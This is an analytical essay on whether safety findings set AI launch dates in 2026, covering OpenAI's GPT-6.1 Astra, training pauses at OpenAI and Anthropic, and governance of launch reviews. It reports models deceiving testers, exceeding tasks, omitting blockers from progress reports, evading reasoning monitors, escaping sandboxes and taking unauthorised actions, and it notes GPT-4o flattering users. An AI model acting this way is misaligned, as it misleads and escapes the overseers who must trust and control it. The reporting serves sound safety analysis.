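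The release looked hurried. OpenAI had planned to publish its announcement at 2 p.m. Eastern time, but most people could not read it until almost two hours later. Forlini (2026) found that the company then changed several benchmark scores, in some cases raising Astra's and lowering those of Anthropic's models. Six days later, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

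The late web page is a little odd if the rest of the company had spent weeks waiting for the safety teams, because the people who wrote the announcement should have had plenty of time. Managers may have fixed 3 September in advance, and everyone was rushing to meet it. Or the safeguards may have passed late and OpenAI may have launched as soon as they did, leaving little time to check anything else. The late page is consistent with both explanations.

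### Whether testing or safeguards took the time

The tests that raised concern about Astra took days. Confirming the result took until 1 September, but that probably didn't delay the release much, because OpenAI had been preparing safeguards for a Critical model since 7 August. Most of the extra time seems to have gone into building and checking those safeguards. Engineers trained better refusals into the model, put stricter limits on high-risk accounts, and adapted the company's internal monitoring system for customers.

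Outside testers seem to have gained little from the weeks of delay. AISI noted that it had "a limited amount of testing time" to study how easily Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, so OpenAI published the card without those results. A likely reason is that some of the safeguards were part of the model. If engineers were still training better refusals into Astra in late August, they had no final version to hand over, and outside testers had to fit their work into the days left. A delay for safety can therefore leave testers as rushed as they would have been without one.

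### GPT-6.1 Astra

The evidence is clearer for the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped its plan to release the model in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. According to Jackson, the model did badly in alignment tests, deceiving more readily and going beyond its task more often than its predecessors. Ray adds that it went beyond its task without checking back for further directions.

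Nearly everything the public knows about this finding comes from OpenAI, which ran the tests, set the standard and explained the result. That makes the finding hard to check. Jackson described the decision as seemingly unilateral, so OpenAI can't easily blame a regulator for it.

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had postponed the model or dropped it. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported a delay, while Moon (2026) reported a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI dropped this version but said that it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (the product of the long first training run) while it worked on the faults, so it kept some of what it had paid for.

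OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to release it in October, but test results stopped the release. Withholding a nearly finished model is stronger evidence that safety findings affect launch dates than a long review is, because a long review, such as the six months before GPT-4, can fit within the slack in a schedule. If managers had been fitting the review to the date, they would probably have launched Astra in October and described its faults in the system card.

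The decision also looked likely to hurt OpenAI's business at the time. It became public the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, where a new flagship model would have been an obvious attraction. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity, and answered that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. He also pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which OpenAI would have noticed. OpenAI confirmed the story only after the Journal reported it, which is also some evidence against a publicity stunt, although companies sometimes leak news on purpose.

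The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra thus comes close to meeting all three conditions for treating a delay as evidence that a company puts safety first. OpenAI had planned a launch month, it gave safety as the reason for the delay, and its managers had grounds to expect a loss. It is unclear whether everything else was ready, because OpenAI has not said whether it had enough chips for an October launch or whether the product teams had finished.

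Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. A sceptic could argue that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was short of chips, since a company in that position might well sell its small, cheap models and hold back the largest. But it could also have sold the large model at a high price or rationed it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It would also have had little reason to say publicly that its next model was deceptive, which would be embarrassing for a product line that customers already use. It is harder to rule out that GPT-6.1 Astra was also a disappointing product, since a company would rather announce a safety problem than a weak model.

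OpenAI lost less than a company with nothing else to sell would have, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and was still its best public model. A struggling company, or one that a rival had just overtaken, would have found the same decision much harder.

OpenAI seems to have had some warning. In August, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. If GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them, OpenAI kept its October plan for more than a month after the first signs of trouble and changed it only when the launch was close. Keeping the plan would have been reasonable if engineers expected to fix the problem in time.

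There may be other withheld models that the public doesn't know about. Forlini reported that an unnamed, unreleased model played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders don't know whether that model had a launch date. If the Journal had not learned about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI might have released its next model a few weeks later without mentioning Astra.

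### A bad result after launch

On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and used fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads this work at AISI, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was not certain of it and sometimes attacked targets it had described as real.

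OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in use. The next day, it added an appendix to the system card about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on the model. So within two days OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and described a new use for GPT-6 Astra, which had deceived people in simulations. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did worse on OpenAI's own tests and GPT-6 Astra runs under a monitor. Withdrawing a model breaks the products customers have built on it, so a company will probably demand stronger evidence before it withdraws a model than before it postpones one. If so, a finding that comes three weeks after launch has much less effect than the same finding three weeks before.

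### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. If the new model took the old one's place, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind:

From 31 October to 17 November = 17 days

From 1 October to 17 November = 47 days

OpenAI may also have planned a November model from the start. In that case, its customers missed one version and got the next on time.

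*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's safety report that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a mild form of the dishonesty that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently considered it important enough to measure, because its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

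OpenAI withheld a model that was more deceptive than its predecessors and released one that behaved about as well as the model already on sale. The company may therefore only require that a new model not be clearly worse than the last one, which is an easier standard to meet than an absolute level of honesty. This is a guess from two cases, and checking it would require GPT-6.1 Astra's full scores.

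Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, thinks this standard would be too low. He already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Similar scores could therefore hide worse behaviour outside the tests, and if he is right, GPT-6.2 Astra may have passed partly because it was harder to test.

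Testing took up little of the 50 days, so extra testers would not have kept the October launch on schedule. After testing found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, engineers still had to repair it. They can deal with a dangerous ability largely by putting filters and monitors around a model, but deception is part of how the model itself behaves and usually requires more training.

The repair may not have taken all 50 days. OpenAI also made GPT-6.2 Astra cheaper and better at professional work, and it was still improving the model shortly before launch. Early reviewers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon, which are ordinary product problems. According to Keverenge, OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. A safety finding very probably stopped the October launch, but product work may have set the new date of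 17 November.

Safety tests also led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 before its release. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz judged that this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI had not announced a date for GPT-6.2, so there is no way to tell whether, or by how much, the adjustment delayed the release.

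### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said the aim was for safety and security measures to keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model.

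Once a model is finished, the stated condition makes safety work a binding constraint almost by definition. The pause ends when the filters are ready, so finishing them a week sooner brings the launch forward by a week. But if the filters were ready in January and the next model would not have been ready until March, the pause would have delayed nothing, even though Anthropic had announced it in good faith and kept to it.

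Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, this case also has no earlier launch date for comparison. The pause covers only general releases, so Anthropic can still give new models to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. This brings in some revenue and shows engineers how people use the model, which reduces what Anthropic loses by waiting.

It isn't clear that a safety finding prompted the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said the training delay was not due to a specific incident or concern, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". If the same is true of the release pause, it was a precaution, unlike both Astra cases, in which OpenAI acted after bad test results.

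The pause also had a political purpose. The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law for frontier AI and described Anthropic's own steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". One of its proposals would block the deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic could sincerely want better filters and also want to show lawmakers that waiting for them is practical. In that case, the pause may have begun on 30 November because the essay was ready, regardless of the state of the filters.

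Anthropic's decision to hold back releases on its own was also a change of position. Nine months earlier, in February, it had dropped a commitment to pause the training of models it could not control, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. The two decisions don't directly contradict each other, because a company that pauses releases can keep working on its models, and so gives up less than if it paused development. But they do show that a company's willingness to wait can change within a year, in either direction.

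Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, less than two weeks after they began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors did not seem to expect a heavy loss. Managers could not have counted on the rise, given how investors had reacted to safety problems in September. Still, the pause would have been stronger evidence of sacrifice if the shares had fallen.

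Anthropic is mainly waiting for safeguards to be built. It uses testing to decide whether the filters are good enough, and that decision could be quite flexible. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios in August that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Unless Anthropic commits in advance to a performance level for the filters, its managers could wait until a rival's launch begins to hurt the company and then decide that the filters have improved enough.

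## Whether delaying training delays a launch

When Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026, he also said that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated this as a delay of the model's public release. The mistake is understandable, because delaying training usually delays the launch too. But the company can make up some of the lost time during the work between the start of training and the launch, and the launch may not be delayed at all if it would have had to wait for something else anyway.

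Safety work can interrupt training because models in training are already dangerous enough to need containing. During reinforcement learning they write code and use tools, and a model that escapes its test environment can do real damage before the company has planned a launch. A company may also delay training its next model because it doesn't yet know how to make that model behave well enough.

### OpenAI's pauses

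After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the other work item by item. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and expanded their monitoring of training.

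OpenAI said it paused training because of the break-in and the early signs that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August because it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

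The two-week pause affected models that were close to release, so it could have delayed a launch by up to two weeks. OpenAI named it as one cause of Astra's delay. The hold on the largest run probably didn't delay Astra, because the first customers got Astra six days after the hold ended, which left very little time to complete that run and test the result. If the hold delayed any launch, it was probably a later model's.

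The new safeguards also slow training after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference (running a model to produce answers) that it covers. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so if OpenAI had no spare chips, a run that used to take ten weeks could take up to twelve. Monitoring would then add two weeks, as long as the pause itself, to every run of that length.

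On Friday 25 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models again. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving its agents, according to the Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the company's research models had used a configuration error that month to get limited internet access. By 23 October, OpenAI was training again, in environments cut off from the internet. Before resuming, it had its strongest models attack these environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), found new routes to the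 internet, and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

This pause may explain part of the wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 50 days after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deception. Up to 25 of those days fell within the pause. If engineers needed the paused training to correct the deception, they may have lost those days to a security problem in a different model. But OpenAI paused only the training of its most capable models, and it's unclear whether that included the work on GPT-6.2.

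### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model had kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company then cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test.

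Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, contrasted the pause with Anthropic's assurance on 14 August that it didn't need to pause. The pause lasted several weeks and became public around 1 September, so it must have begun at about the time of that assurance. Outsiders can evidently miss a training pause while it is happening, which makes it hard to connect one with a late launch.

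Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. This could delay a launch even if training never stopped, because those engineers would otherwise have been building the products that use the model.

The delay Amodei announced in November came at an earlier stage. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first training run, from November to January because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

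When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the chips for post-training them, as it would have done anyway. In that case the pause would not slow Anthropic down. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a sham, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" the run, which implies an earlier plan, but that plan could have been anything from a rough intention to a fixed booking of chips.

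Anthropic also restricted how its own staff use new models. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This rule doesn't prevent Anthropic from selling the model, and safety testing may well fill those two weeks anyway. The rule is more likely to delay the next launch, because researchers now use AI models to build new ones and would have to work with an older model for two more weeks.

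### From a six-week delay to a launch date

Suppose a company plans to start pretraining in week 0. Pretraining takes 12 weeks, post-training six and safety testing four, so the model is ready in week 22. The company also needs enough chips to serve customers.

Launch = the later of (start + 12 + 6 + 4, the week the chips are ready)

Starting six weeks late moves the end of testing from week 22 to week 28. What happens to the launch depends on the rest of the schedule:

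| Situation | Launch if training starts on time | Launch if it starts six weeks late | Launch delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ready in week 20 | Week 22 | Week 28 | 6 weeks |
| Chips ready in week 26 | Week 26 | Week 28 | 2 weeks |
| Chips ready in week 30 | Week 30 | Week 30 | None |
| Chips ready in week 20; research during the wait shortens pretraining by two weeks and testing by one | Week 22 | Week 25 | 3 weeks |
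| Chips ready in week 20; work during the wait prevents a fault that would take five weeks to repair | Week 27 | Week 28 | 1 week |

In the second and third rows, the schedule already had slack, which absorbs some or all of the delay. In the fourth row, researchers keep improving their methods while the main run waits, and testers prepare their tests in advance. The company could also use the better methods to make the model more capable instead of finishing sooner. The launch would then be the full six weeks late, but customers would get a better model than originally planned.

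The last row is the most favourable to Anthropic's approach. Repairing a deceptive model takes more training, as OpenAI learned with GPT-6.1 Astra, so six weeks of alignment work before training may save nearly as much time afterwards. If the repair would have taken eight weeks, a company that did the alignment work first would launch two weeks sooner than one that didn't. Nobody can know this in advance, and it is hard to show afterwards because nobody can measure how long an avoided repair would have taken.

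If managers still want to launch in week 22, they can also make the worse choice of taking some of the six weeks from testing, which comes last. The company could then truthfully say that it had delayed training for safety, even though its testers had less time than they would have had without the delay.

Anthropic's next model may resemble the third row, except that its release pause depends on misuse filters instead of chips. If the filters are ready only after the model has passed its tests, the training delay will have pushed back the launch by less than six weeks, or not at all.

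A pause in reinforcement learning comes later than a delay in pretraining, so fewer steps remain in which to make up the time. A two-week pause near the end of a project could therefore push back the launch as much as a six-week delay at the beginning would.

### The estimate of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how Anthropic's six-week delay affects the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities, rather than the date of a launch. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones those capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

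The group's model simulates AI research that speeds itself up. Better methods and more computing power produce more capable AI, which takes over more of the research and helps find still better methods. The group assumes this feedback loop is already well under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot.

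The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic postponed one run "while not stopping R&D", as Lifland put it. Methods that researchers discover in December can go into a run that starts in January, so the later run starts with better methods than the November run would have. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models instead of their training. Dangerous capabilities may also be several models away, which leaves plenty of time to catch up. Anthropic does lose the help its researchers would have had from the new model during the delay.

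By the same reasoning, the 14-day wait should matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model and takes away the most useful research tool each time. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a delay of 37 days for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. Any error in the model would affect both results, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

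Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, got a larger figure by multiplication. If there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, and no progress during each 14-day wait, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thought even this was hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of his because, in their model, researchers keep working with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse.

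All these forecasts are very uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the model, says that nobody should trust such a model completely. But the six-week and three-day delays are consistent, because a launch date belongs to one product, whereas the forecast concerns when any AI reaches a certain level. Customers could get the next Claude six weeks late while dangerous capabilities arrive three days late, or get it on time under the 14-day rule while those capabilities arrive weeks late.

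### Whether the pauses are substantial

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so by that measure he has a good case, though the delay matters less if a rival slows down at the same time. One of StanislavKrym's readers remarked that safety problems had held up OpenAI for about as long. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in the summer and up to four weeks in the autumn add up to as much as six weeks, but they may have affected different models.

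Mowshowitz judges Anthropic by how much safety he thinks the world needs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to copy "woefully inadequate". He accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but wrote that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. The summer pauses at both companies look partly forced, because each had just learned that its models could act outside a test. Anthropic's November delay, which no incident prompted, is stronger evidence of a willingness to give up a launch date.

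Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan in September that the summer pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to what he asked for, since it has a fixed length and applies to each new frontier model. The company has also given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. If that access extends to training schedules, the three organizations could check whether a November run was really planned.

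## Whether a safety review can refuse a launch

A safety review can hold up a launch only if the company acts on a bad result. If managers overrule the reviewers, skip the review, or rewrite the rule that the model failed, the launch goes ahead on schedule. OpenAI acted on a bad result in September 2026, when it cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Earlier objections at Google and OpenAI had mixed success.

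### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release. Executives turned them down because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left and founded Character.AI, which makes a competing chatbot.

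That refusal held for well over a year, and two leading engineers left Google over it. But Google also had commercial reasons to be careful. Most of its revenue came from advertising, much of it beside search results, and people have less reason to look at those results when a chatbot answers their questions directly. So the safety objection may have held partly because few executives badly wanted to launch.

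In response to ChatGPT, Google planned to accept more risk in releasing AI products and to speed up its reviews, the New York Times reported in January 2023. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed AI products for responsible use, had told colleagues in December 2022 that some compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

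Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA, to people on a waiting list in March 2023. The Times reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the release because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled their risk assessment. Gennai disputed this, saying that she had added more risks to the assessment and passed it to senior leaders, who had then approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards and disclaimers. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not responsible for recommending whether to launch it.

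If Gennai is right that the reviewers never had a veto, nobody broke a rule, but that is hardly better evidence that a review could have changed the date. Engineers had improved the model since 2021, and it might have won approval under the old standard. But Google reportedly lowered the standard within weeks of a rival's success, so competition more likely explains the timing. The executives may also have judged the danger correctly, since the chatbot made mistakes in its limited release but did not cause a catastrophe.

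### OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new uses of GPT-4 before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, later found that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

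Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Citing Hagey's account, Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *OpenAI #12* that Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, described the test at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the risk had been huge. The test covered one country and was far smaller than a general launch, but people were using the model before the reviewers had assessed it.

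The trial also brought out a dispute over a later model. In a video deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account differed. She then made sure the model went through the board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

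Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a different account. Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati is the better source on this point because she was testifying under oath about something she had done herself, while Molo was describing what he hoped to prove. She also had little reason to invent a review that makes OpenAI look better, since she now runs a rival company and was critical of Altman throughout.

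The review therefore seems to have happened, but only because an executive doubted what she had been told. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference in November 2023, a date that would have been awkward to move. The reported testimony doesn't cover how long the review took or whether it put that date at risk, so it is evidence only about whether managers could skip the review.

OpenAI's directors had more formal power than the safety board because they could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not use it to stop a launch they hadn't heard about. Toner said they learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after employees and Microsoft objected. Mowshowitz argues convincingly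 that they fired him over his honesty and management, and that the popular story of a revolt by safety advocates is false. Still, misleading accounts of safety approvals were among their complaints, and Toner and McCauley both left OpenAI's board when he returned.

Toner's testimony was less critical of the reviews themselves. She said there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

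### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI squeezed its final tests of the original GPT-4o into a week. The update it sent to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 went wrong for a different reason. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained how the update had passed. The automated tests looked good, and people who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had only their impressions as evidence, because none of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

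The trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on users' approval, and people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training that kept flattery under control.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. Previously, a tester who disliked a model's behaviour needed a measurement to win the argument. The new rule at least gave testers a formal ground for objecting without one. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour of this general kind, but that model had also failed measured tests, so the case doesn't show that testers' judgement alone would be enough to block a launch.

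### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI now

OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits above that group. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee can halt a release. Altman gave up his seat on the committee in 2024. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to change its corporate structure.

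Kolter described the power more mildly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, but executives would find it hard to refuse one from a committee that two states are watching. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

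Even a committee that had never refused a model could affect launch dates. If product teams expect a refusal, they may fix the model or postpone the launch before they ask for approval, leaving the committee nothing to reject. But a committee willing to approve anything would have the same public record. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or only words on paper, and that nobody knew which yet.

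The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that outsiders could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The index also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This change would make a refusal harder to reverse, but someone would still appoint the group's members and write the rules they apply.

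### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI added an exception to its own rules on 15 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update finished rolling out. The revised Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's.

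The exception could bring a launch forward. In the earlier hypothetical schedule, the chips arrive on day 75 and a safety repair ends on day 85, so the repair sets the launch date at day 85. Suppose a rival releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards on day 70. If managers then decide that the repair is no longer required, they can launch on day 75, when the chips arrive.

A sensible argument for such an exception is that when a dangerous ability is already freely available, ten more days of work on one company's safeguards may protect very few people. If several companies adopt the same exception, however, the least careful of them can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, but its own leaders decide whether it has met them.

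In the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, and none got better than a C+ overall. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger level. They also objected to a pattern of companies not having to apply their rules strictly if competitors don't follow similar ones. The index warns that this encourages a race to the bottom.

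Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades also rest mainly on public evidence, and according to the index, it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

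### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not control a model. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as Axios reported. According to the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic would instead consider a pause depending on what its competitors were doing.

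This example illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of disaster is 2% if a careful company builds the most capable model first and 5% if a careless one does. The careful company has a 60% chance of being first if it keeps going. If it pauses, that chance falls to 20%, but the extra safety work cuts the risk from its own model to 1%.

Risk if it keeps going = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%

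Risk if it pauses alone = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

If the careless companies carry on exactly as before, pausing makes the company's own model safer but the world more dangerous. If the pause shames them into better safeguards, or leads a government to require them, the risk from their models might fall from 5% to 3%.

Risk if it pauses and others improve = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6%

With these numbers, pausing is the better choice if it lowers the others' risk below 3.75%. Anthropic and its critics disagree largely about how much influence one company has. One reviewer for the index judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which probably overstates Anthropic's influence, since OpenAI had added its exception for rivals ten months earlier.

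The argument also assumes that the company doing the calculation is the careful one. Managers at every leading company can believe this about their own company, and if they all do, nobody pauses. According to the index, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said by June 2026 that they supported having the option to slow down or pause. Both made it conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together under terms outsiders could verify, and neither offered to pause first.

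Even if Anthropic is right about training, its argument is weaker for launches, because researchers can still work with a finished model that the company hasn't launched. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause training and still kept a firm rule against launching an unsafe model.

Its conduct later in the year fits this distinction fairly well. In April, it kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and it launched the safeguarded Fable 5 only in June. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had paused general releases, although it was no longer required to stop training unilaterally. OpenAI delayed Astra more than a year after loosening its own rules. So looser rules did not lead to less waiting in 2026. But the models had also become much more dangerous, and companies with stricter rules might have waited even longer.

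### Whether a changed rule is a weakness or a correction

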